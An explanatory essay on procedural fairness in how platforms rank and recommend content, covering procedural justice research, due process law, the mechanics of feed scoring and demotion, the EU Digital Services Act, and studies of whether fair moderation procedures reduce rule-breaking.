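# Procedural fairness in how platforms rank and recommend content

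## What is procedural fairness, and how does a feed rank content?

Procedural fairness, which psychologists usually call procedural justice, is the fairness of how someone makes a decision, rather than of the result. For example, a judge who refuses to hear the defendant has used an unfair procedure, even if the verdict is right. Lawyers have argued about fair procedure for centuries, and psychologists have run experiments on it since the 1970s, mostly with courts, police forces and employers in mind.

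Online platforms also make decisions, far more than any court does. Each time a person opens a social media app, a video site or a search page, software picks a few dozen items out of millions and orders them. Few people scroll to the bottom, so the order largely determines what they see and whose posts reach an audience. Software that selects and orders content for each user is called a recommender system. To judge whether a platform runs one fairly, a reader needs to know what psychologists and lawyers mean by a fair procedure, and what the software does between the time someone posts and the time someone else sees it.

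### What people count as a fair procedure

The experiments began with John Thibaut, a psychologist, and Laurens Walker, a law professor, whose 1975 book *Procedural Justice* compared two ways of running a trial. In an adversary trial, each side has a lawyer who gathers and presents its evidence. In an inquisitorial trial, an investigator or judge does this for both sides. Diamond and Zeisel's *Book Review* (1977) examines each of the book's experiments. In one, participants faced an accusation of business espionage in a made-up case. The researchers led some to believe they were guilty and others that they were innocent, and told the rest nothing. They then tried each participant under one of the two systems, ruling for some and against others. Afterwards, both participants and observers favoured the adversary trial. Students in the United States, England, France and Germany also preferred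 it when choosing among four procedures, although French and German courts do not use it.

Thibaut and Walker explained the preference by distinguishing two kinds of control. Process control is a party's control over the evidence and arguments that reach the decision-maker, and decision control is control over the outcome. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005) describes how different procedures divide the two. Parties keep both when they bargain. In mediation, they give up some process control but keep decision control. In an adversary trial, a judge decides, but the parties still present their own cases. In an autocratic inquisitorial procedure, the parties have neither kind of control. On this account, people will let a third party decide as long as they can present their side.

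A larger experiment supports part of that. LaTour, Houlden and colleagues, in *Procedure* (1976), gave 128 students in North Carolina and 128 in Hamburg descriptions of twelve ways to settle an assault claim, without names that might reveal the legal system. Students in both countries distinguished the procedures mainly by how far a third party controlled the decision. Their fairness ratings rose with the disputants' opportunity to present evidence, as the theory predicts. The ratings fell as third-party control grew, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that disputants are content to let someone else decide. But the students thought that the procedures with the most third-party control favoured the side with the stronger evidence, so it is hard to say which feature they disliked.

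Diamond and Zeisel doubted that these experiments could settle which legal system is better. The subjects were college students, and the laboratory's inquisitorial trials were at times parodies of European ones, where lawyers also propose evidence and question witnesses. The objection is sound, but it is weaker against the simpler finding that people care about procedure apart from the result, because later researchers found the same thing among people with real cases.

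MacCoun describes New Jersey's attempt to clear its backlog of car accident suits by sending the smaller ones to quick, non-binding arbitration. The share of cases that the parties settled privately fell from 92% to 45%, because people who would once have settled now took the hearing. Their most common reason was that they wanted to tell their side of the story. In federal courts across nine states, litigants' decisions to accept an arbitrator's award were more strongly associated with their view of the procedure (a standardised coefficient of 0.47) than with the size of the award (0.20). *The Development of a Preference for Procedural Justice for Self and Others* describes a survey of Chicago traffic court, where judges often dismissed tickets without a hearing and many of the drivers left unhappy even though they had won.

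Thibaut and Walker studied disputes. Gerald Leventhal, a social psychologist, wrote in 1980 about allocation, meaning how someone in charge divides up a good among many people. That is closer to what a feed does with attention. Leventhal proposed six rules, which Tyler, in *What Is Procedural Justice?* (1988), defines. The feed examples are added here:

- Consistency: similar treatment across people and over time. Two accounts that post the same video should meet the same rule.
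- Bias suppression: the procedure keeps out favouritism and other outside influences, such as a platform's wish to please a large advertiser.
- Accuracy: the procedure leads to decisions of objectively good quality. A filter for spam should catch spam.
- Correctability: people have a way to get a wrong or unfair decision changed.
- Representativeness: the people whom a decision affects have a part in making it.
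- Ethicality: the procedure accords with general standards of morality. Reading private messages to improve a ranking might fail this rule even if the ranking got better.

Tyler points out that the two theories overlap only at representativeness. Even there, Leventhal left it unclear whether people need a say in the process, the decision or both. His wider list of six rules seems to capture more of what people mean by fair. *Aircraft Noise Distribution as a Fairness Dilemma*, which applies the rules to airports and their neighbours, cites a meta-analysis in which they together predicted perceived fairness better than process control alone did.

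The rules can also conflict. Tyler gives the example of a magistrate who fits each sentence to the offender, and so will give very different sentences for the same crime. This improves the quality of the decisions but makes them less consistent. A recommender system has this problem in an extreme form, since its purpose is to treat the same post differently for different readers.

The psychologist Tom Tyler tested the combined list on 652 Chicago residents who had recently dealt with the police or the courts. Seven factors independently shaped whether they thought the authorities had acted fairly. Several came from Leventhal, including bias, the quality of the decision and the chance to correct errors. But residents also judged whether officials were honest and were trying to be fair, which rules cannot guarantee. The criteria for fairness varied with the kind of encounter but hardly differed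 between kinds of people, so those that mattered most in dealings with the police or courts may not matter most to people using a feed.

Later work reduced these findings to four elements, and researchers now largely agree on them, according to *Procedural justice and forensic mental health* (2023). Voice is the chance to give one's side and have the authority take it seriously. Neutrality means the authority applies known rules evenly and openly. Respect covers courtesy and regard for a person's rights. Trustworthy motives means people can believe the authority is sincerely trying to do right by them. In *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, Tyler groups voice and neutrality under the fairness of decision-making, and respect and trust under the fairness of treatment. Fairness of treatment was added later. Tyler said on the University of Virginia School of Law podcast episode *Common Law S4 Ep 4*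 that the original work had not recognised respect or trust as important, and that Thibaut and Walker might not recognise the field they had founded.

The Social Media Governance Initiative (SMGI), a group at Yale Law School, has adapted the four elements for technology companies in *The Procedural Justice Framework for Tech Professionals*. The guide describes a parent who posts a photo of an unclothed child running through a sprinkler. If the platform explains politely that it removes such pictures to protect children from predators, most parents will accept the decision and may trust the platform more. According to the guide, a text box gives users a real voice in an appeal, but a "submit" button alone does not. Its examples and the field studies it summarises concern removed posts, and a removal is far more visible than a drop in a feed.

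MacCoun warns that if people value being heard even when it doesn't affect the outcome, an authority can win goodwill by giving them a hearing without acting on what they say. The SMGI guide recommends giving users a voice partly on the ground that it works regardless of the result. A text box that nobody reads might also make users feel fairly treated, at least until they found out. Surveys of perceived fairness therefore cannot by themselves distinguish a fair procedure from one that only appears fair.

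### The legal elements

Due process, the legal form of procedural fairness, partly avoids that problem because it does not depend on how anyone feels afterwards. According to *Ethical Review of Animal Research and the Standards of Procedural Justice*, the standards that bind public authorities come from the old doctrine of natural justice, which requires an impartial decision-maker and a fair hearing for everyone with a legitimate interest in the outcome. Nobody may judge their own case, and decision-makers must step aside if they have family or professional ties to a party, or prejudices that could affect how they see the case.

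*Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) is a central modern case in the United States. John Kelly, a welfare recipient in New York, had twice asked a caseworker for an explanation, and both times the caseworker refused him an interview. The Supreme Court held that a state must hold a hearing before it cuts off welfare benefits. LaTour and colleagues stress that the Court described the requirements for this hearing in detail. The recipient must get notice and the reasons for the proposed cut, and must be able to argue in person and question adverse witnesses. An impartial official must then decide and state the grounds for the decision.

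Add a right to have someone else review the decision, and the usual legal list is complete. It matches the psychologists' lists only roughly.

| Legal element | What it gives the person | Nearest of Leventhal's rules | Nearest of Tyler's elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Knowledge that a decision affects them | None | Neutrality, through openness |
| Reasons | The rule and the facts behind the decision | None | Neutrality |
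| Hearing | A chance to answer before or after the decision | Representativeness | Voice |
| Impartial decision-maker | Someone with no stake in the result | Bias suppression | Neutrality, trustworthy motives |
| Review | A second look by someone else | Correctability | Voice, in part |

None of Leventhal's rules requires decision-makers to give notice or reasons. In a court or an office, people usually know that someone has made a decision about them, so a theorist can take that for granted. In a feed, people often don't know. If a post reaches 200 people instead of 2,000, its author can't tell whether the cause was a penalty, a slow afternoon or a busy news day. Without notice, the author doesn't know whether there is a decision to appeal.

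### From millions of posts to an ordered feed

Most large feeds follow roughly the steps below, although some newer systems combine several of them into one large model. Platforms differ in the details and keep many of them secret.

Scoring every post each time someone opens the app would take far too long, so the system first uses fast, approximate methods to select hundreds or thousands of candidates. These might include recent posts from accounts the person follows, posts that people with similar histories enjoyed, and posts on subjects the person has spent time on. A search engine selects candidates using the words of the query. A post that isn't selected won't be ranked for that person, even if it would have ranked highly.

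For each candidate post, a statistical model then estimates a separate probability for each way this user might react, such as liking the post, replying, sharing it, watching to the end, hiding it or reporting it. Engineers train the model on records of what users did with earlier posts. The probabilities reflect whether a post is true, important or well made only so far as those qualities affect what people click.

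Next, the system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. The sum is the post's relevance score, which largely determines its place in this person's feed. All the numbers in the following example are invented.

| Reaction | Estimated probability | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Reply | 0.03 | 10 | 0.30 |
| Report | 0.001 | −100 | −0.10 |
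| Relevance score | | | 0.30 |

The reader is more than three times as likely to like this post as to reply to it, yet the possible reply adds three times as much to the score. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a report cancels the contribution from likes. The probabilities are estimates that can be right or wrong, but people at the company chose the weights, and their choice reflects a view of what the feed is for. A platform that gives replies a weight of 10 will show more posts that start conversations and quarrels.

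After scoring the posts, the platform applies its policies. It may demote a post that it classes as borderline by multiplying the post's score by a fraction, so that the post stays up but ranks lower. It may also delist an item or account, which means leaving it out of recommendations or search results, and it can do this as early as the candidate stage. Diversity rules then rearrange what remains, for example to keep one account from filling five places in a row. Finally, the platform inserts advertisements and shows the person the feed.

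Suppose the invented post competes with a rival that scores 0.25 and that people like but never reply to or report. The invented post scores 0.30, so it ranks higher. A week later, a similar post by the same author scores 0.15 and ranks below the rival. The platform may have cut the weight on replies from 10 to 5 for every post, or it may have demoted this one post by half. Or the model's estimate of the chance of a report may have risen from 0.001 to 0.0025. Any one of these changes would bring the score down to 0.15, and they all look the same to the author. If the weight changed, the author would want to know who changed it and whether they announced it; if the post was demoted, whether it really fell under the policy; and if the estimate rose, whether it was any good.

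The feed also scores each post separately for each reader. The same post might score 0.30 for one follower and 0.02 for another, so it has no single rank that the platform could report to the author or restore after an appeal.

### Who has a stake in the procedure

Unlike a trial, which has two parties and a judge, a ranking has at least five interested parties, and they want different things from a fair procedure.

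The author of a post is the party most like a defendant. Authors may depend on their reach for income or political influence, so they want to be told about any measure against them, with reasons and a way to contest it. They also want to know that rivals meet the same rules. But places near the top of a feed are scarce, so raising one post lowers others. If everyone with a legitimate interest in the outcome is due a fair hearing, the competing authors are due one too, and there may be thousands of them.

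Readers, who face no accusation, may still not know why some things appear in their feed and others never do, or have any way to change it. *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (2026) takes up a similar question about Kiva, a website where people lend small sums to borrowers around the world. Participants weighed having Kiva order the loans, say by the time left to raise the money, against letting lenders filter and sort the loans themselves, and a personalised selection against a broad one. Autonomy kept coming up when they talked about fairness. In Thibaut and Walker's terms, a lender who does the sorting has some decision control, which a litigant gives up but a reader might reasonably keep. Readers' wishes can also conflict with an author's. A reader who hides or reports posts wants this to affect the ranking, while the author may see the same reports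 as a campaign.

The platform writes the rules, applies them and earns money from the result. Venkatesh, Tyler and colleagues (*In a New Light*, 2021) point out that platforms live on advertising, so they gain by highlighting extreme or salacious material if it holds people's attention. By the standards of natural justice, the platform is a judge with a stake in the case. Platforms can also gain from fair procedure, since users who trust them may stay longer and follow their rules more willingly. Their reasons for secrecy are not merely self-serving, because spammers can use published rules to work around them. The SMGI guide reports that many platforms hid their rules early on for this reason, and argues that doing so reduced their legitimacy.

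Regulators cannot investigate every post that ranked low, so they need evidence about the system as a whole. They look to records and audits, and they care whether a company's account of its ranking is true. Authors and readers have reason to want limits on regulators too, because a regulator is part of the state and has its own views about what people should read. Regulators may also be talking to the wrong people within a company. Venkatesh and colleagues observe that outsiders usually deal with policy and legal staff, while the engineers, designers and product managers who build the service have more influence over how it governs its users.

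Finally, researchers want data and the freedom to test a platform without its permission. They can find patterns that no single author or reader could see, such as a whole language group losing reach. They need records of what real people saw and did to do this, but those people may not want to share them.

### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 regulation on online platforms and search engines, goes further than any other law in turning these interests into duties. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) outlines it. The Act covers platforms of all sizes but puts the heaviest duties on the largest, those that about 10% of the EU population use each month and that the European Commission has formally designated. The Commission added Reddit and Roblox to its list of very large online platforms in August 2026, and ChatGPT to the matching list of search engines.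 It enforces the Act against these services itself, while national authorities deal with the smaller ones. Under Article 17, platforms must give users a statement of reasons when they restrict their content or accounts, and Article 21 lets users take a dispute to a certified independent body outside the courts. The largest services must also assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning harms to society or to fundamental rights that arise from their design or use. They must pay for independent audits, give researchers access to data, explain their algorithms to regulators and offer at least one feed that is not based on profiling the user. If the Commission suspects a breach, it can demand information, open an investigation and issue preliminary findings. The company can end the matter at that stage by making binding commitments. Otherwise, if the Commission finds a breach, it can fine the company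 up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

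## Which ranking decisions call for fair procedure?

The DSA's duty to give reasons applies when a platform restricts someone's content, but it isn't obvious when a ranking counts as a restriction, since every post in a feed except the first sits below another. If 100 million people open an app ten times a day and the system scores 500 candidate posts each time, it produces 500 billion scores a day. No platform could explain every score to the post's author or hear appeals against them all, and hardly any author would want to read the explanations. A workable rule has to limit notice, reasons and review to a small share of ranking decisions, and there must be a good reason for leaving out the rest.

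### Moderation and curation

Leerssen (2023), in *An end to shadow banning*, distinguishes moderation from curation. A platform moderates when it classifies content under a policy and imposes a sanction, and it curates when it selects and orders material for relevance. Removing a post is moderation, and showing a cookery video to someone who watches cookery videos is curation. A demotion looks like curation from the outside because it only changes the post's position, but the platform demotes the post because of a policy.

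The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) treats demotion as a form of content moderation. Its definition of moderation includes measures that affect the "availability, visibility or accessibility" of content, and according to Iptegrity's *Shadow bans*, a Dutch court readily decided that those words cover a shadow ban. Recital 55, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, names demotion in rankings and recommender systems as an example. But Article 17(1) requires a platform to give reasons only for restrictions it imposes on the ground that the content is illegal or breaks its terms. If a post ranks low because the system predicts that it will bore the reader, the article doesn't entitle the author to an explanation, however many views the author loses. A Swiss draft law on communication platforms, published by the country's communications office, BAKOM, applies the same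 test. It counts demotion as a restrictive measure if the provider demotes content because it suspects a breach of the law or of its terms.

The platform X has described its own practice in similar terms. In a statement quoted in Techdirt's *DSA Ruling* (2024), it called restricting the reach of posts "one of our existing enforcement actions."

Several scholars doubt that anyone can define demotion well enough to regulate it. A post is either online or removed, and an account is either active or suspended, but every post in a feed has some rank, and there is no normal rank to compare it with. According to Leerssen, the legal scholar Rachel Griffin objects that nobody can say what level of visibility a person has a right to. Tarleton Gillespie, who studies platforms at Microsoft Research, concluded that platforms could hardly be transparent about reducing visibility, since it is unclear what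 to compare the reduced visibility with.

Leerssen defines demotion by the stages of the ranking process. Facebook's published account of its feed separates relevance scoring from later "integrity processes", which test posts against rules on matters such as spam and borderline content. Relevance scoring optimises for engagement, and the integrity processes then lower scores for other reasons. If the relevance score is the baseline, a demotion is any later reduction of it. A platform can then tell an author whether it demoted a post, because its software applies demotions at an identifiable step. It is much harder to work out how many views the post lost, since early views lead to later ones, but the author can contest the demotion without knowing that.

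This answer seems right but incomplete. It treats the engagement score as the normal state of affairs, even though people at the company chose what goes into that score.

### Four ways to lose a place

In the earlier invented example, a post scored 0.30, which would rank it above another post with a score of 0.20. If the platform classes the first post as borderline and multiplies its score by 0.5, the score falls to 0.15 and the other post ranks above it. At least three other changes would have the same effect on this reader's screen.

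| What changed | Post | Rival | Where else it has an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The platform applies a policy multiplier of 0.5 to the post | 0.15 | 0.20 | The same post, in every reader's feed |
| The model halves this reader's estimated chance of replying, to 0.015 | 0.15 | 0.20 | Nowhere |
| Engineers cut the weight on replies from 10 to 5 | 0.15 | 0.20 | Every post that people might reply to |
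| The platform applies a bonus of 1.6 to the rival | 0.30 | 0.32 | Every post that the rival overtakes |

The first two rows are the closest comparison because one post loses half its score in both. They differ first in reach. A low prediction applies to one reader, and the prediction for the next reader may be high. The multiplier lowers the post's score in every feed, including those of the author's most devoted followers. Some of them will still see the post near the top, because its score for them falls from 0.80 to 0.40 and still beats the rival's. The author loses the readers for whom the post beat the rival only before its score was halved.

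Demotions and low predictions of a reader's interest also differ in what the author could say in reply. A demotion rests on a claim about the post, for instance that it contains near-nudity, and a hearing could bring out facts the author may know, such as that the picture comes from a breast cancer leaflet. A low prediction rests on a guess about a reader's tastes, which the author knows less about than the platform does. Only the reader may be able to correct a bad guess, by searching for the author or changing a setting, so a hearing for the author is the wrong remedy.

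A demotion also carries blame, unlike a low ranking for a post that is likely to bore readers. It means the company thinks the author came close to breaking a rule, and repeated findings of this kind can lead to limits on the whole account.

Engineers could get around this distinction by building the reduction into the relevance score. If they replaced the multiplier with a term for the estimated probability that a post is borderline, weighted at −0.5, and that probability were 0.30 for the invented post, the term would subtract 0.15 and the score would fall to 0.15, as before. The ground and the result would be the same, but there would be no later reduction to disclose. Leerssen foresees this sort of evasion, compares it to open-meeting laws that push politicians into private conversations, and concludes that regulators must examine the ranking process themselves. The wording of Article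 17 may help them, because it depends on the ground for a restriction and does not mention the stage at which the software applies it. On that reading, a term that estimates whether a post complies with policy is moderation wherever the engineers put it, while a term that estimates whether the reader will like the post is curation.

Some terms both predict a reader's reaction and reflect a judgment about whether the post breaks the rules. One is the probability that this reader will report the post, which has a weight of −100 in the invented example. People report posts partly because they think the posts break the rules.

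### Paving a street and raising a tax

American courts faced a version of this problem in two tax cases from Denver. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the city had paved a street and divided the cost among the owners of the land along it. The owners could object in writing, but the council set each one's share without hearing them. The Supreme Court held that they were entitled to a hearing at which they could argue their case, however briefly, and offer proof if they needed to. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), Colorado officials raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40%, and an owner complained that nobody had heard him. The Court found no right to a hearing. Justice Holmes wrote that when a rule applies to more than a few people, giving each a direct voice in its adoption is impracticable. He distinguished *Londoner* because it involved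 a small number of people whom the city had singled out "in each case upon individual grounds".

A demotion resembles the paving charge, because the platform applies a standard to one post based on facts about that post, and the author may have evidence that the platform lacks. A change of weights resembles the tax rise. In 2016, Facebook added reactions such as "Haha", "Wow" and "Angry" beside its Like button, and at first counted them as a stronger sign of engagement than a Like. According to Leerssen, citing Washington Post reporting, the company later noticed that "Angry" was associated with low-quality content and disinformation, and cut its weight to zero. Many authors must have lost reach. A hearing about their own posts would not have helped them, because the company had made no finding about those posts. They might have had a lot to say about whether the new weight was wise, but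 that is an argument about a rule, which calls for publication and perhaps consultation beforehand.

The comparison fails in several ways. Most obviously, the constitutional right to due process binds governments, so neither case requires a private company in the United States to give its users a hearing. The cases offer a way to sort decisions by whether they call for a hearing, but a legislature would have to require companies to provide one.

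Holmes also argued that the taxpayers who got no hearing had power, immediate or remote, over the people who made the rule, because they could vote. People who use a platform can't vote out its engineers, and an author whose audience is on one platform can't easily leave. So the case for letting general rules pass without individual hearings is weaker for platforms, unless something else takes the place of the vote. Published rules, outside audits or supervision by a regulator that answers to voters might do so.

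A change of ranking weights also affects authors unequally, because it takes reach from some and gives it to others. By contrast, a 40% rise in all property valuations leaves each owner's share of the city's tax unchanged.

The last difficulty is scale. *Londoner* concerned a few landowners, while a platform's classifier may make individual findings about millions of posts a day. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek, whose argument Leerssen reports, thinks content moderation is more like administration by a large bureaucracy than like judging. Leerssen adds that even this may overstate the role of human judgement. If a classifier mistakes medical photographs for pornography, it will repeat the mistake thousands of times. A successful appeal restores only one author's post, so someone has to look at the pattern of errors to fix the rest. Demotion by classifier therefore needs both kinds of procedure,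 an individual remedy for the author and a check on the classifier.

### Harder cases

Limits on whole accounts are also individual decisions, and they call for fair procedure more strongly than the demotion of one post because they lower future posts that no reviewer has seen. Instagram can bar either a single post or an entire account from promotion, as the German think tank SNV pointed out in comments on the design of the DSA's public database. The Art Newspaper's *Invisible by numbers* (2023) describes the artist Spencer Tunick, who photographs crowds of nude people and spent months under restrictions on Instagram. Tunick deleted artwork and posted only harmless material until the restrictions ended, and within a week the account grew from 204,000 to 294,000 followers. One artist's account can't show how much such limits usually reduce reach, but it shows why someone whose livelihood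 depends on an audience would want a hearing.

A platform can make content ineligible for recommendation through a general rule or an individual finding. A general rule might limit recommendations to videos longer than five seconds or accounts more than a month old, and an author can check whether it applies. An individual finding might be that a particular video is too suggestive to recommend. Findings of this kind are in one respect easier to regulate than demotion, because an item is either eligible or not, and no one has to determine what its normal rank would have been. Leerssen notes that researchers have built tools that test automatically whether Twitter had delisted an account from search.

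Suppose a platform decides to halve the score of every post about politics. The decision is general, like the tax rise, so people who dislike it have a complaint about policy. But software must still identify the political posts, and it may misclassify some. A nurse whose post about a hospital's opening hours was classified as political could accept the rule and still object that it doesn't apply to that post. The rule needs publication and debate, and people affected by its application need notice and a way to correct mistakes. Article 17 might not cover either the rule or its application, because a post about politics is neither illegal nor, on most platforms, against the terms. If the terms included the rule that political posts rank lower, a lawyer could argue either way about whether Article 17 applied.

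A change that looks like a general rule can also be a sanction. Engineers who cut the weight on links to news sites in general have made a rule, but cutting it for only one site singles out a publisher, even if the change is made in the same table of weights. Whether the decision rests on "individual grounds", in Holmes's phrase, is a better guide than the form of the change. The number of people affected isn't a safe test either, since thousands of people may share one site's articles.

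The bonus in the last row of the table is a harder case still. The platform has made no finding about the invented post, whose score remains 0.30, yet its author has lost a place because someone favoured the rival. Article 17 covers restrictions, so it gives the displaced author no right to reasons. A hearing would also be odd, since the author has no accusation to answer. Even so, a bonus for a business partner violates Leventhal's rule of bias suppression as much as a penalty for a critic would. Authors can't check such favours one by one because they don't learn of them, but an auditor with access to the list of bonuses could.

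The Act also leaves out one group that clearly faces sanctions. Under Recital 55, platforms need not give reasons for restricting deceptive, high-volume commercial content spread by manipulating the service, for example with bots. Notice would help the people who spread it avoid detection. Leerssen finds the exception narrow and rather rigid. It does not cover accurate commercial spam or political spam. The holder of a new account with no followers has the same right to reasons as someone who has posted for years.

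### How common are these restrictions?

Whether platforms can feasibly provide individual procedure depends on how many such decisions they make. *Beyond Removal* (Saurwein, Birrer and colleagues, 2025) defines visibility reduction, divides it into four main types and examines how platforms use it. It draws on the DSA Transparency Database, a public register run by the European Commission, to which online platforms must send the statements of reasons they issue. The database is the obvious place to look for a count, and in late July 2026 the Commission's site showed about 3.24 billion statements from the previous six months.

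Most of that total has little to do with feeds. According to *EU DSA*, a website that compiles monthly totals from the database, a few marketplaces dominate it, and Google Shopping alone delists hundreds of millions of products a month. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collected 630 million statements from the second half of 2025 for the eight largest social media platforms, or about 3.4 million a day.

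The database's categories don't show what share of restrictions are demotions. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) compares the types of restriction that the same eight platforms reported in the 353 million statements they filed in the database's first 100 days. The visibility category includes demoting a post, but also removing it altogether, restricting it to adults or switching off replies, so there could be far fewer demotions than visibility restrictions. Account limits are also difficult to count, because the database has no clear way to record some of them.

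The platforms also report very differently. *When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) examined statements from March to October 2024. TikTok filed 646 million and X filed 628,000, about a thousandth as many, although X openly describes limiting reach as part of its enforcement. X's statements dealt mainly with synthetic media, and 99% of its recent ones reported purely manual decisions with no delay, which the study judged implausible. Across the eight platforms, an average of 41% of recent statements cited "scope of platform service" as the ground, a label broad enough to cover nudity, age limits or the wrong language. *Big data, small answers* (2025), by the same four researchers as *Beyond Removal*, assessed the database itself and judged that it falls short of its legal objectives.

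Older figures from Facebook suggest that reductions can greatly outnumber removals. According to Gillespie's *Reduction*, the company said in July 2021 that it had removed 18 million pieces of COVID-19 misinformation and had labelled and reduced the visibility of 167 million more. That is about nine reductions for each removal. The ratio may not hold elsewhere, because the figures cover one subject during a pandemic and Facebook did the counting. But if platforms commonly treat borderline material this way, notices and appeals that cover only removals leave out most of the people moderation affects.

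### How much procedure is enough?

Once a court decides that someone is due a fair procedure, it must still decide how elaborate that procedure should be. The US Supreme Court's usual method comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits after officials reviewed a questionnaire and reports from doctors. He could respond in writing before the benefits stopped, but could get a hearing only afterwards. The Court weighed three things: the private interest at stake, the risk of error under the existing procedure and the likely value of further safeguards, and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards. It ruled against Eldridge. Disability benefits did not depend on financial need, unlike the welfare payments in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, so losing them usually did less harm, and written medical evidence left less room for error.

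The same three considerations can justify one part of a procedure but not another. Suppose a platform demotes ten million posts a day and gets 5%, or 500,000, of them wrong. If a person spent two minutes checking each demotion before it took effect, the platform would need about 42,000 reviewers working eight-hour days. That is out of proportion to the loss of some views on an ordinary post. An automatic notice costs almost nothing to send, and if 2% of the authors then asked for a review, about 830 reviewers could handle the work. A human check in advance might be affordable for limits on whole accounts, where the stakes are higher and the decisions are fewer.

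Leerssen recommends something similar. The DSA ties notice, explanation and appeal together, so a platform owes all of them or none. He suggests that lawmakers separate them, because in some cases an explanation or an appeal would be too expensive or help an attacker, but the author could still learn from a bare notice that there is something to contest. He also points out that platforms reduce visibility, as a milder measure than removal, mostly for borderline material, and perversely tell the author less than they would about a removal. Mistakes are most likely in these cases, so authors have a strong claim to notice under the second *Mathews* consideration.

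The method fits platforms imperfectly. In *Mathews*, judges weighed a citizen's interest against a public one. A platform weighs the author's loss against its own costs, so it has a stake in the result. It also may not know its error rate, since authors who don't know their work was demoted can't report a mistake. Readers and rival authors have interests too, which the three considerations don't obviously cover.

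The largest difference is timing. If Eldridge had won his later hearing, the government would have paid him the benefits he had missed. A post about tonight's council vote, however, gets most of its readers today. The platform can lift a mistaken demotion next week and restore the post's score to 0.30, but few people will be looking for the post by then.

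## Do fair procedures change how people judge and use platforms?

Fair procedures might change what people think of a platform and whether they follow its rules. That might make them worth having even when they do little for a post, such as when its score is restored after its readers have gone. SMGI's guide predicts that users who break a rule and feel fairly treated will be less likely to break the rules again.

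Researchers have tested this mostly on people whose posts a platform removed. The results apply only partly to ranking, because people whose posts were demoted often don't know that someone made a decision about them, as people whose posts were removed do.

### Rule-breakers on Facebook and Twitter

Tom Tyler and his colleagues Katsaros, Meares and Venkatesh tested the prediction in two studies of Facebook users whose posts the company had taken down. In both, people who rated the procedure as fair were less likely to post something that broke the rules later. This correlation may not be causal, because someone who already respects Facebook's rules may both accept the takedown and behave well afterwards.

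The second study also included an experiment. The researchers randomly chose some users to receive a message that stressed the fairness of Facebook's procedures, and sent the others nothing. Those who got the message broke the rules less often afterwards. Because the choice was random, this is evidence that the message caused the change, but it is less clear which part of the message had the effect. *Procedural Justice and Self Governance on Twitter* (Katsaros, Tyler and colleagues, 2022) describes the treatment as education about the rules in the week after the removal, so people may have behaved better simply because they now knew what to avoid. The message also came after the takedown, so it could not have made the takedown fairer. The experiment shows that what a platform tells people can change their behaviour, but not that a better procedure would.

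Knowing the rules seems to matter by itself. Katsaros and colleagues cite work by Matias showing that posting the rules on Reddit's science forum made newcomers more likely to follow them. *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019) studied Reddit users whose posts had been removed. Those who had read the guidelines or received an explanation were more likely to see the removal as fair and to post again. This finding is another correlation, and people who read guidelines probably differ in other ways from those who don't.

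In the much larger Twitter study, the company showed a survey invitation to 186,405 users in mainly English-speaking countries who had broken its rules on hateful conduct, abuse or self-harm within the past 30 days. Twitter had made them delete the offending post before they could use the service again. Of those invited, 10,487 started the survey and 6,385 finished it. The researchers linked the answers to Twitter's records of violations in the six months before the survey and the 90 days after it. 22% of respondents broke a rule again in those 90 days.

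The researchers first tested what predicted people's overall judgment that the process was fair. Seven questions about procedure, such as whether Twitter had explained its decision, had a combined standardised coefficient of 0.52, compared with 0.35 for agreement with the decision. The researchers then tested whether overall fairness predicted reoffending. It did so weakly, with a coefficient of −0.05 in the abstract and −0.07 in the diagram of the model. Past violations were a stronger predictor, at 0.13.

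By a rough calculation, someone whose sense of fairness was one standard deviation above average would have had about a 19% or 20% chance of reoffending, instead of 22%. If the link were causal, raising everyone's sense of fairness by that much would have meant about 5,000 fewer repeat offenders among the 235,626 accounts that met the survey's criteria. But the whole model, which included past violations, explained only 3% of the variation in reoffending. When the researchers added people's values to the model, caring about safety on Twitter (−0.08) predicted lower reoffending slightly more strongly than perceived fairness did (−0.06).

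The sample may also be unrepresentative, because about 94% of the people who saw the invitation ignored it, and anyone who had quit Twitter in anger never saw it. Twitter also supplied the data, and its *What procedural justice taught us about fairness* describes Meares, one of the researchers, as an adviser to the company.

Many of these people needed an explanation more than a punishment. Twitter had notified all of them of a violation within the past month, yet a quarter said that it had no rules about behaviour or that they weren't sure whether it did. A third said they had thought their post was appropriate, and only 1.6% said they had wanted to harm someone.

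More experiments could help settle the causal question, but Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2023) point out that a randomised trial of moderation means leaving some harmful posts up, which malicious users could exploit. This is a serious obstacle to testing removal but much less of one to testing procedure, because a platform can remove every violating post and randomise only what it tells the people who posted them.

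### Who decides, and whether people agree

In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) tested how bystanders judge moderation decisions. They showed 93 American Facebook users four decisions each, about posts that an earlier group had disagreed over. They randomly assigned each post an outcome (left up or taken down) and a decision-maker (a paid contractor, an algorithm, an expert panel or a jury of users). Participants learned only at the end that the decisions were not real. They answered five questions about each process, on matters such as trust and impartiality, which produced a legitimacy score with a range of 20 points.

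Expert panels scored 1.81 points higher than algorithms and 1.68 points higher than juries. The researchers had expected juries to do best because they were the democratic option. The other differences, including the panels' lead of about one point over contractors, were too small to be statistically significant in a sample of this size.

Whether people agreed with a decision affected the score more than who made the decision. The score differed by about 7.4 points between people who most disagreed with an outcome and those who most agreed. This comparison slightly overstates the effect of agreement, because it sets the two extremes of a five-point scale against a single change of decision-maker. But even one step along the scale changed the score by 1.87 points, about as much as replacing an algorithm with an expert panel.

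Procedural justice theory also predicts that a good procedure should help most when people dislike the result. Pan and colleagues found no sign of this. When participants disagreed with a decision, the perceived legitimacy of the expert panel fell about as much as that of the algorithm. With 93 participants, they could have missed a modest effect, but they probably would have detected a large one.

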